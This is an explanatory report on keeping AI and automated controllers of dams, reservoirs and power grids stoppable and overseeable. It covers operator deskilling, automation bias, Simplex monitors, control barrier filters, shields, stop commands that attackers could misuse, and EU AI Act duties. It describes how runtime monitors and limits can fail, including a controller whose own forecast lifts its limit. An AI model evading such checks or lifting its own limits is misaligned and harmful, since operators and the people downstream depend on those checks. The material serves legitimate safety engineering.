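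In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. Those operators have since retired. The Maeslant barrier closed for three storms in its first 26 years, so someone working there for a decade could expect to see about one storm closure. The team must get most of its practice from the yearly test closure and from exercises.

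Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or at least practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies. The most successful automation hardly ever needs a person to step in, so it may need the largest training budget. Operators may welcome the practice, since she knew of one plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present.

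### Experiments on the degree of automation

Bainbridge argued mostly from examples. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) tested the idea by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by how much the machine did and by how well people performed, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A value of +1 means that performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means that it always got worse.

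| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people felt it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation improved normal operation and usually made the work feel lighter, but people coped worse when the automation failed. The results varied a good deal. Awareness fell in five experiments, rose in two and showed no effect in four.

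The sharpest change came when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that made this change, the correlation with manual performance after a failure was −0.90, although not all six measured it. On the scale of delegation for infrastructure AI, this change falls between forecasting and advising. An operator who approves every reservoir release may still lose the ability to choose one, because the software chooses for them.

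Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and the ranking method ignores how large each effect was. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same trade-off among expert operators in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study had not properly tested for the trade-off. DOA stands for degree of automation, and the lumberjack effect is their name for the trade-off, because taller trees fall further. In another exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that experimental data can predict how people will perform in any reasonably complex system.

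*Impact of Automation*, Balfe's study in a railway signalling simulator, also reports results that favour automation. Workload fell as automation increased, even during disruptions, and performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But the signallers still had their automation when the trains ran late, while the operators at IJmuiden faced a failure of the control system itself.

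The trade-off gives a water or grid company good reason to test its own operators. The size of the effect in student experiments is a poor predictor of its size in those operators.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice or alarms instead of checking other information. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task with gauges that were always correct. Some also had a computer that pointed out events and recommended actions. Students without the computer responded to 97 per cent of the events. Students with it responded to only 59 per cent of the events it missed. When it recommended an action that the gauges showed was wrong, they followed it 65 per cent of the time.

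Wrong AI advice can mislead professionals too. *AISIM* studied general practitioners and radiologists in cases where an AI tool's top three suggested diagnoses were all wrong. Doctors who used the tool had 3.8 times the odds of agreeing with it as doctors who worked without it. If a doctor would make the same mistake 10 per cent of the time unaided, that raises the figure to about 30 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, ranging from 1.6 to 8.8 times the odds, and specialists did not do clearly better than general practitioners.

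Doctors did better in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, where some of the AI's advice was plainly dangerous. For example, when a patient's blood pressure was already high, the AI recommended much more of a drug that raises it. Most of the 38 clinicians promptly rejected the unsafe advice, and many asked for a senior colleague. A few changed their minds when an experimenter playing a nurse urged them to accept it.

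The two medical studies are compatible if people catch absurd errors but miss plausible ones. An operator would probably refuse to release 2,400 cubic metres a second from a small reservoir. A recommendation of 80 when the right figure is 60 would attract much less attention, though it could lower the reservoir by half a metre in 14 hours.

The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to control rooms. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, criticises the field's dependence on lay people recruited online. In about a third of the studies it reviewed, researchers imitated an AI system instead of using a real one. Few such experiments last long enough to reproduce the years of good experience that make an operator stop checking.

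### Measurements of lost skill

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies to measure skill before and after AI arrived. It covers four centres in Poland that had begun to use software that highlights possible growths in the bowel. The study compared examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (uncertainty range 1.6 to 10.5).

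The study was not a randomised trial, so something besides the use of AI may have changed. The centres carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI, and busier doctors may have found fewer growths. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have paid less attention when the software was off, which would produce the same figures but be easier to reverse. Either lost skill or reduced attention would concern a utility that expects its staff to take over at once.

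People who rely on automation may lose the ability to work out what is happening before they lose manual skills. In a 2014 experiment, Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with various automatic functions switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly sound even though they seldom practised it, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without the map display or recognising a failed instrument. If dam operators are similar, they will still know how to move a gate but will take longer to recognise that it needs moving.

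CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills to run equipment manually, but utilities have published little evidence comparable to the Polish study's. A utility could collect some by timing its staff on the same simulated failure every year.

### AI advice in grid control rooms

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes TenneT's GridOptions as one of the first AI advisory tools in a power grid control room. The tool identifies lines that may overload up to 24 hours ahead and shows operators several ways to reroute the power, with evidence for and against each. The operator chooses a plan and arranges the switching. Having several options leaves the operator more to decide than a single recommendation would, which may preserve some of the skill that the experiments showed to be at risk.

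In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested the tool with all eight senior operators who use it. Each worked through 11 small tasks in the control room. None failed a task, though some needed help, and the average score was 90 out of 100. Their trust in AI averaged 69. Three operators also rated the tool's workload at zero and its usability at 92. The researchers had picked two of the three because those operators had already done well.

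The study shows that experienced operators can use GridOptions when they have time. The AI never gave poor advice during the test, so nobody yet knows whether these operators would catch a bad plan, or how long it would take them. Viebahn and colleagues suggest testing operators with poor advice next, and under more stressful conditions.

AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, has prepared for harder tests. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's report to the European Commission for the year to September 2025, lists 12 scenarios and 62 performance measures. Some software simulates failures and cyberattacks, and other tests cover workload and trust. The report gives no results from operators. As of February 2026, the project planned to bring the components together at the French grid operator RTE in April (AI4REALNET,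 2026).

Koster and colleagues found another difficulty when they asked TenneT's operators to think aloud at work. Operators have time to question a plan a day ahead, when forecasts are uncertain, but little chance to do so close to real time, when they know what the problem is. They can therefore check an AI adviser's advice most easily a day ahead, when it matters less than it does close to real time.

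Newer proposals give more of the preparatory work to language models. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that would run grid simulations and summarise the results under human oversight. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) mentions an assistant called GAIA that leaves the final decision to dispatchers. People keep their authority in both designs, but engineers who no longer run the simulations themselves would get less practice at spotting an implausible result.

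Better displays may help with some of this. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that operators performed better when displays showed what the automation of individual components was doing. A further experiment did not show the same benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures, which is closer to what an AI agent does.

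A supervisor may also have to understand decisions made in other control rooms. In the grid simulations described by RAND, operators without AI fell behind because operators with AI chose from a much wider range of actions. Real operators may adapt better than simulated ones, since they can phone neighbouring operators. But even an operator who knows their own controller well could run out of time trying to understand another operator's.

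### Does requiring a supervisor make a system safe?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks that legally requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the required oversight. The policies then make a flawed system look acceptable because a person is formally in charge, and they shift blame for its mistakes from those who chose to buy or build it to that person.

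Green's examples come mainly from public administration and the courts, where no one has to act within 21 seconds. His argument is stronger for power grids. Spain's control room already had qualified staff on duty at 12:33, so a rule requiring a human supervisor would have made no difference.

The usual reply is that supervisors with training, practice and real authority do better, and there is some evidence for this. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) gave 24 people a computer that diagnosed faults in a simulated plant. Participants who had seen it make mistakes during training checked its later advice more thoroughly. But thorough checking takes time, so this training helps most where the process is slow.

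A supervisor must be prepared to do limited harm quickly, so authority matters. In 2021 ERCOT's staff cut off thousands of megawatts of demand within minutes, which left people freezing but kept the grid running. According to the official task force, operators in Ohio might have prevented the 2003 blackout by disconnecting at least 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron. They had about 20 minutes after the danger became apparent, but nobody gave the order. The two cases differ in many ways besides training and authority.

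Green could accept most of this reply. He wants agencies to show that the proposed oversight works in practice before they use an algorithm. The owner of a dam or grid could stage unannounced failures in a simulator, time the four steps and compare the slowest results with the time the process allows. If the supervisors are regularly too late, telling them again to stay alert is unlikely to help.

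### When the override causes the accident

People can also intervene too soon. On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. About two minutes later, emergency pumps automatically began to replace the water. An instrument appeared to show too much water, so within about three minutes the operators had shut down one pump and reduced the other to a fraction of its flow. Roughly half of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

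The operators had full authority and noticed, decided and acted quickly, but they had misunderstood the problem. A light on the control panel seemed to show that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. In a failure like this, pressure to take over faster can leave less time for understanding the problem, the step that needs it most.

Even a good supervisor will make many mistaken overrides if the controller is usually right. Suppose a controller gives 100,000 commands, of which 100 are wrong, and its supervisor stops 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 1 per cent of the right ones. That makes 90 useful overrides and 999 mistaken ones, so about eleven in twelve overrides are mistaken. The supervisor still reduces the total harm if a wrong command does more than about 11 times as much damage as a mistaken override.

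Operators at a reservoir in dry weather should be free to stop a release on suspicion, because stopping a correct one usually delays it by an hour, while letting a wrong one through could drown someone. At the Maeslant barrier in a storm, stopping a correct closure could flood the land around Rotterdam, so operators should need much stronger evidence to stop a closure than to start one that the computer has failed to order.

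## How can a system be built so that people can always intervene?

No operator could have saved the Iberian grid in the last 21 seconds before collapse became unavoidable. People can influence a failure that fast only by deciding in advance what the equipment will do when the main controller fails or someone switches it off. If those preset actions keep the process safe for a few hours, a crew has time to take over.

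### What should happen when the controller stops?

The simplest arrangement is to hold the last command, so a reservoir gate stays where it is. This works well if a data link drops for a minute, but not in the storm that fills the hypothetical reservoir in less than three hours, because the gate has to open further. Holding also preserves a bad command. If the controller fails just after ordering a very large release in dry weather, the flood downstream continues until someone reaches the gate.

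Another option is to move the process to a safe state, if it has one. The Maeslant barrier is not safe for long in either the open or the closed position. A state that is safe for one machine can also endanger the system around it. Disconnecting the generators in Spain protected them from high voltage but raised the voltage for the rest of the grid. A large stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) programme cannot be stopped abruptly without danger, so Stardust's requirements include a gradual shutdown.

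If a process needs continuous control, engineers can hand it to a simpler fallback controller that they have checked. The fallback will also fail if it depends on whatever made the main controller fail. For example, if a reservoir's level gauge has stuck, a fallback that reads the same gauge will repeat the main controller's mistake. An operator who knew about the gauge would do better to hold the gate at a release slightly above the highest likely inflow and accept some loss of water.

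CISA and its partners advise operators to ensure that every process that uses AI can revert to conventional automation or manual control. They also recommend setting thresholds for switching away from the AI and including in emergency plans how staff would bypass or replace it. The guidance is voluntary, and each operator has to work out which response suits the process.

### The Simplex architecture

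The best-known design for such a handover is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s and proposed for industrial computers in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on dangerous equipment and update software while the equipment was running.

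The architecture has three parts: a main controller that performs well but that nobody has verified, a simple verified fallback, and a monitor that switches between them. At a reservoir they would work as follows:

1. The monitor reads the water level, and the main controller proposes a command for the gate.
2. The monitor works out how high the water could be by the next check if the gate carried out that command.
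3. If the fallback could still keep the water below the limit from there, the command goes to the gate.
4. If it couldn't, the monitor discards the command and the fallback takes over.
5. When the level is safe and steady again, the main controller can resume.

Sha explains in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the monitor only needs to know that a command will leave the system in a recoverable state. It doesn't have to judge whether the command is a good one. His example is a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify. A simple check tests whether its output is in order. If the check fails or time runs out, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

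Simplex suits neural networks, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it because complete verification of realistic learned systems remains out of reach. With Simplex, engineers need to verify only the monitor, the fallback and the separation between them and the main controller. Sha adds that the fallback must run on time and keep working through every fault the designers have assumed. It can still fail if a fault occurs that they didn't think of.

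A second copy of the main controller would make a poor fallback. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that copies share design faults, which are common in learned components. *GURU* (2026) cites nuclear power, where software faults shared by identical copies are the main concern and the established defence is to use different designs. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller uses control laws from the older 747. The more complex main controller is supposed to stay within conditions that the secondary one can handle. This protection requires maintaining two designs and having staff who understand both.

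Sha's approach also treats people as unverified components. He describes a pump that lets a patient in pain release more morphine but must stay safe whatever the patient does. A monitor at a dam could check an operator's commands in the same way. At Three Mile Island, a monitor that blocked the operators from cutting the emergency cooling might have saved the reactor core. But on the 737 MAX, software acting on a false sensor reading repeatedly overrode pilots who were right. Engineers can route ordinary human commands through the monitor and provide a separate physical control for when the monitor is wrong.

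### When should the fallback take over?

The monitor has to switch while recovery is still possible. Suppose a stormwater basin overflows at 10 metres and the water rises by 0.5 metres an hour. The fallback's only action is to open a gate, which takes an hour to open fully, and the monitor checks the level every half hour. Then

switching level = limit − rate of rise × (opening time + time between checks)

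= 10 − 0.5 × (1 + 0.5) = 9.25 metres

In the worst case, the water is just below 9.25 metres at one check, so the main controller stays in charge. Half an hour later, the water has reached 9.50 metres and the fallback starts to open the gate. An hour after that, the gate is fully open and the water is just below 10 metres. If engineers had set the switch at 9.5 metres, the water could have reached 10.25 metres.

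The calculation assumes that the water never rises faster than 0.5 metres an hour, that the gauge is exact, that the gate has power and starts opening at once, and that it can pass all the incoming water when open. It also assumes, pessimistically, that no water gets through until the gate is fully open. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Switching level |
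|---|---|
| None | 9.25 m |
| The gauge may read 5 cm too low | 9.20 m |
| The monitor checks every 5 minutes | 9.46 m |
| The gate opens steadily, and when fully open lowers the water by 0.5 m an hour | 9.62 m |
| A crew needs two hours to reach the gate and open it by hand | 8.75 m |
| The water can rise by 1 m an hour | 8.50 m |

This safeguard reduces the storage available to the main controller. In the original example, the controller can't use the top 75 centimetres of the basin, or the top 1.5 metres if engineers allow for a storm twice as fast. Better knowledge of the fallback reduces this loss. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that a Simplex system can let its main controller operate only in the region from which engineers can prove the fallback will recover. Their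 version, for mobile robots, recalculates that region as conditions change and chooses between several fallbacks. It stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

The system needs a separate rule for returning control to the main controller. If the main controller resumes as soon as the water drops below 9.25 metres, it may fill the basin again, and control will keep passing back and forth. Setting a lower level for the return, such as 8.5 metres, prevents this. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor returns control once the system is safe and stable. At a dam it would be wiser to let an engineer decide, because the monitor can't determine why the main controller let the water get so high.

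### Control barrier functions

Simplex removes the main controller from command completely. A control barrier function instead changes its command by the smallest amount that keeps the process within limits. For the basin, the rule could be

rate of rise ≤ 0.5 × (10 − level)

with the rate in metres an hour and the level in metres. The water may rise by 0.5 metres an hour at a level of 9 metres, by 0.25 at 9.5 metres, and not at all at 10 metres. Suppose the basin has an area of 72,000 square metres, and at 9.5 metres the main controller's command would let the water rise by 0.5 metres an hour. The filter, the software that applies the rule, then adds 5 cubic metres a second to the release, which halves the rise. At 9 metres or below it leaves the same command alone.

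*Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) describes the guarantee as forward invariance, meaning that a process that starts in the safe region stays there. If its assumptions hold, the proof covers any main controller, including a neural network. This could help grid companies because, according to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025), they may be unable to check every new controller, and manufacturers may not want to disclose how their controllers work.

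The proof depends on a model of the process. If driftwood blocks a fifth of the flow through the basin's gate and the filter's model doesn't include this, the filter releases too little extra water and the level settles at 10.25 metres. If the gauge reads 30 centimetres too low, the filter holds the water at 10.30 metres while the screen shows 10.00.

The equipment must also be able to carry out the filter's commands. If the 0.5 in the rule were 5, the filter would do nothing until the water reached 9.9 metres. The gate would still take an hour to open, and even if it opened steadily and could pass all the incoming water by the end of that hour, the level would reach 10.15 metres. Albustami and colleagues use a more elaborate condition that accounts for delays between a command and its effect. When no permitted command can keep every limit, their filter picks one that keeps the violation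 small.

Engineers can include false readings in the proof if they can say how far off the readings might be. Pantazis, Boelen and Chong (2026), in *Safety Verification for Voltage Control in Inverter Dominated Radial Distribution Networks*, did this for attacks on sensors and actuators in a small electricity network. They showed that customers' voltages can go outside their limits even when the controllers' internal values stay within bounds, so they added conditions on the voltages and on the equipment's output. They tested these conditions in a simulation with five customers.

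Filters also have drawbacks. Jäger and colleagues point out that filters have to solve an optimisation problem during operation and can cause chattering, in which the command jumps rapidly back and forth. At a dam, this would wear out the gate's motor.

### Tests on simulated power grids

*Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, November 2026) describes a test on a standard simulated grid with 39 buses, the points where lines, power stations and customers connect. Inverters, which connect equipment such as solar panels and batteries to the grid, supplied power at five buses, and conventional generators supplied it at five others. Each inverter had its own filter, which used only local measurements and so needed no communication link. The filters had to keep the frequency at the inverters within 0.07 hertz of the normal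 60.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese simulated sudden increases in demand of 300, 150 and 75 megawatts at three places. Without the filters, the frequency at several inverters fell below the limit. With the filters, it stayed within the limit at all five inverters, both in the simplified model used for the design and in a much more detailed one. The filters also worked when inverters replaced two of the generators.

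The filters failed when the inverters could not supply enough power. After the researchers capped the inverters' output, two inverters reached the cap and the frequency at one fell below the limit. The filters also failed when their response time rose above about 0.012 seconds. These violations began earlier and grew faster in the detailed model than in the simplified one, so a margin that looks sufficient in a design model may be too small on a real grid. In the mathematical analysis, measurement errors could also cause violations that a faster filter would not prevent.

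The test paired the filters with conventional controllers, so it doesn't show how well the filters would work with a neural network that repeatedly pushed the system toward the limit.

Besides simulating a few cases, Albustami and colleagues use reachability analysis, which calculates a region containing every state the grid could reach under a stated range of disturbances. If that region stays within the limits, the grid is safe under all those disturbances. Their certificates cover a gentle scenario in which demand grows by 2 per cent. Their harsher simulations increased demand by as much as 20 per cent and included conditions in which no permitted command could keep the grid within the limits. On the 39-bus grid, they could supervise the voltage at only seven buses, partly because buses without a generator had no local means of correcting it.

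Some commands, such as whether to disconnect a power line, are choices between distinct options, so a filter can't adjust them slightly. A shield instead simulates each proposed action and rejects any that would break a limit. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Malik (2026) tested a shield on a small simulated grid that lost a line, in runs of at most 200 steps.

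| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak load on a line, as a share of its limit | Average rejections per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| The same kind of controller with a shield | 158 | 114% | 24 |
| Two-level learned controller with a shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield helped, but lines still exceeded the limit it was supposed to enforce. It checked only one step ahead, and in Malik's setup it replaced a rejected action with no action, which is the same as holding the last command. After a line fails, doing so may overload the others. On a larger grid, all the controllers kept the grid running to the end, and adding the shield to the simple controller slightly raised the peak load, from 88 to 91 per cent. The exact figures deserve little weight because the paper has a single author and its text still contains an instruction to insert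 the final charts.

A less ambitious approach compares the learned controller with an existing one. *Learning-Augmented Online Control for Decarbonizing Water Infrastructures* (2025) proposes this for the pumps that fill drinking water tanks. Its safety rule compares the learned controller's risk with that of a traditional controller designed to keep the tanks at a safe level. A utility may find this easier to accept than a proof about its whole network, but the comparison protects customers only if the traditional controller is safe.

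### Limits and independent safety devices

Limits on the size and speed of commands are easier to build and understand than a filter. They don't require a forecast, and a few lines of code in the local controller can enforce them. But they slow the response when speed matters. Suppose the hypothetical reservoir's release can grow by no more than 20 cubic metres a second each hour, to give people in the river bed time to leave. In the storm that brings in 240 cubic metres a second, the gate starts at 40 and opens as fast as the limit permits. The water reaches the top of the dam after 3 hours and 20 minutes, about half an hour later than if the gate had never moved. The limit would have to be at least 36 cubic metres a second each hour to save the dam.

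Engineers could allow faster opening in a storm, but then someone has to define what counts as a storm. If that definition depends on the AI's own forecast, the AI can lift its own limit.

A relief gate with its own float switch avoids this problem, provided it shares no gauge, power supply or network with the main controller. Separation also reduces complexity, as Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum argue in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. A small device that does one thing is much easier to check than a large controller that also protects the dam.

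A float still needs regular tests after installation, because it can jam without anyone noticing. If it jams about once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, the chance that it is already jammed when a flood arrives is about 1 per cent (half a year divided by 50 years). If they test it every five years, the chance is about 5 per cent. Each test requires a crew and may waste some water.

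The device must also be impossible to change remotely. In 2017, intruders broke into the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key that could block new programs, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them. The controllers shut the plant down, apparently because the intruders had made a mistake.

### Keeping manual control usable

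A hardwired control connects a switch to the gate's motor without any software in between. It should disconnect the automatic controller's commands, or the two will work against each other, but it has to leave the motor working, unlike the cut-out switches on the 737 MAX. A hardwired control also removes protection against operators' mistakes. According to Beers and colleagues, the design document for the Maeslant barrier's BesW controller permits a command to push a barrier door out while its dock gate is still shut. In their model, BOS keeps the steps in order, so a team working without it may have to check the sequence itself.

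Local controls are useful only if someone can reach them in time. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five full-time employees, since a week has 168 hours. A company with 30 remote sites can't afford that at each one and will probably rely on a travelling crew. The process at each site must then stay safe until the crew arrives, even when weather closes the roads.

Staff and crews also need a way to communicate with each other and with the equipment. A second data link helps only if it uses a different supplier, cable route and power source, and it adds another possible way in for attackers that has to be protected. A voice radio with its own battery is slower, but it needs no connection to the control system, so someone in the control room can use it to tell a crew to open a gate.

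Staff at the Polish heat and power plant recovered quickly because they had copies of their control programs. For a learned controller, a useful copy includes the trained model, the exact software version, the settings that convert sensor readings into inputs, and the limits on its commands. Staff should keep the copy offline and test it by loading it onto a spare device, which they will need to buy. They also need to update the copy after every change, because an old one may bring back a fault that engineers have since corrected.

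A supplier that runs the model on its own computers may refuse to provide a copy. CISA and its partners advise buyers to ask whether a product can work on site without a continuous connection to the supplier. They also recommend contracts that let the operator decide when to disable AI features. If the supplier doesn't agree, the utility needs a different controller as its spare.

Rehearsal gives up some of the benefit of automation. Running the older controller one day in seven would cut the energy savings in the DeepMind, Google and Trane cooling tests from 9 and 13 per cent to about 8 and 11 per cent. That small loss is worth accepting to confirm every week that the fallback still works. Manual practice carries more risk, because a trainee can cause a flood as easily as a bad controller can. Crews can practise on the real gate in calm weather and use a simulator for storms.

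### The stop command as a target

A command that stops the controller is useful to an attacker too. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power companies would have been easier if anyone with a password could have sent an emergency stop to every substation. But the command is worthless if a utility protects it so well that its own staff can't use it in time.

The effect of a stop command matters as much as who can send it. If the command cuts power to a dam's gate during a storm, an attacker who gains access to it can cause a disaster. If it instead hands control of the gate to a checked fallback system, the attacker may only waste some water, so the utility can make the command easy to use with less risk. The fallback must also be secure, because an attacker may trigger the handover to exploit a weakness in that system.

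Two-person authorisation requires two people to approve a command separately. It protects against one stolen password, one dishonest employee and some honest mistakes. It also adds delay. If each person answers within ten minutes 95 per cent of the time, two named people will both answer in time in only about 90 per cent of emergencies. Letting any two of three people approve the command raises this to more than 99 per cent. Neither arrangement helps much if an intruder controls the computer that checks all the passwords, so the approvals should use separate systems.

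Only the more dangerous commands should require two people. One operator should be able to hand a reservoir to its fallback, but disabling the relief gate, or returning control to an AI that has just failed, should take two. At the Maeslant barrier, halting a closure during a storm is the dangerous action, so it needs the stronger check.

A switch that works only on site forces an attacker to travel there, but the utility's staff have to travel too. At IJmuiden, 78 minutes passed between the water board's call and the closing of the gates. A local switch is also slow when many sites fail at once, and it doesn't stop an intruder who is already on site. It suits settings that staff seldom change, such as the key that lets someone reprogram a safety device.

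CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the control network without giving outside systems permanent access to it. A one-way data link does this, so an intruder in the office network or the AI supplier's cloud can't use the link to reach the control network, but an operator at head office can't use it to send a stop command either. A utility that installs one needs staff inside the control network, or a separate, well-protected route for a small number of emergency commands.

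### What do the functional safety standards accept?

The international standards permit machine learning outside safety functions more readily than inside them. The 2010 edition of the software part of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, but contains little about neural networks that control equipment.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, fills part of this gap. It describes methods and contains no requirements, so nobody can certify a controller against it. It classifies AI partly by how close it is to the safety function:

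| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety function | A neural network decides when to open the relief gate |
| B | Helps engineers develop the safety function | A program suggests the level at which the gate should open |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it | A learned controller shares a gauge with the relief gate |
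| D | Is outside and too well separated to affect it | The relief gate has its own gauge, power and motor |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can check class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra tests, monitoring or a conventional backup. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk enough. A large neural network that decided when to open the relief gate would probably be in class II or III. At level D the class hardly matters, because the safety of the dam doesn't depend on the AI.

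ISO/IEC TS 22440, the project to replace the report, has three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. As a technical specification, it can set requirements that assessors could check a product against. In December 2025, CISA and its partners warned that AI systems may not meet the safety standards required for critical infrastructure, and that most international AI standards suit office computing better than industrial equipment.

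Other industries are also cautious. According to GURU, the US nuclear regulator expects physics-based models in roles that matter for safety. Aviation authorities are preparing to accept some learned components, with independent verification throughout their development. Level D is the easiest approach for a water company to defend, because the company can replace or retrain the learned controller without proving the dam's protection again each time. But it has to pay for the separate gauge, power supply and gate, and keep later engineers from connecting them to the main system to save money.

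## What do laws and regulators require?

A utility can ignore most advice on keeping its systems stoppable unless a law, licence or contract makes it compulsory. The most detailed law on the subject is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires that people can oversee and stop "high-risk" AI systems. Those duties start on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure, and they may never apply to many of the most important controllers. Older American rules for individual industries have less to do with AI, but some do more to ensure that people can still work without it.

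### Stopping in a safe state

Article 14 of the AI Act binds providers, the companies that develop a high-risk system or put it on the market. They must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. People must also be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as water companies, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A utility that builds its own controller has both sets of duties.

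Article 14 of the EU AI Act regulates the AI system, but the danger often lies in the physical process the system controls. A provider could build a faultless stop button for the AI controller at a dam whose staff have no other way to regulate the gate. The dam can't safely be left uncontrolled in a storm, but Article 14 doesn't require a fallback controller or set a time within which people must be able to take over. Article 15 mentions backup plans only as one possible way to make a system robust. The EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities requires the organisations it covers to plan for continuity and train their staff, but only in general terms.

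The Act also does little about a supplier that withdraws its model. The supplier must agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access needed to comply with the Act, but that provision does not require it to keep the model running.

Providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, without an outside assessor. National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules and can impose fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. For large companies, the higher of these two limits applies.

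These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems already in use in December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030.

The exemption covers a type of system, so it also applies to units installed later. If a manufacturer sells one pump controller in November 2027, a private water company can install another of the same model in 2031 without any of the new duties applying, provided the design hasn't changed. That condition is hard to apply to learned controllers, because daily retraining can change what a controller does while its documented design stays the same.

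### Which controllers count as high-risk?

Annex III of the EU AI Act (European Union, 2024) covers AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets such terms. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post by the software vendor Secure Privacy.

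The law firm briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions in the draft, all of which a system must meet. Its makers must intend it as a safety component, its use must fall in one of the listed sectors, and a government must have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity under the 2022 directive. The same pump controller could therefore be high-risk at a large water company but outside the Act at a small one. Governments had until July 2026 to name their critical entities, but in September 2025 most had yet to implement the directive, according to Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive*.

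Draft examples appear in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its help desk for the Act.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Water | A pressure sensor that uses AI; a prediction of sewer overflows that affect drinking water | No example given |
| Electricity | Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning the control room of a likely outage |
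| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights; linking water levels to the management of locks | Analysing traffic without changing any signals |

The line between high-risk and other software is hard to apply in a control room. A program that finds anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions, but the European Commission also lists such a program as not high-risk if a human operator checks its findings. The same software could fit both descriptions. The Commission also does not count 15-minute forecasts of grid imbalances as high-risk, because their link to harm is indirect, although it accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability and the electricity supply.

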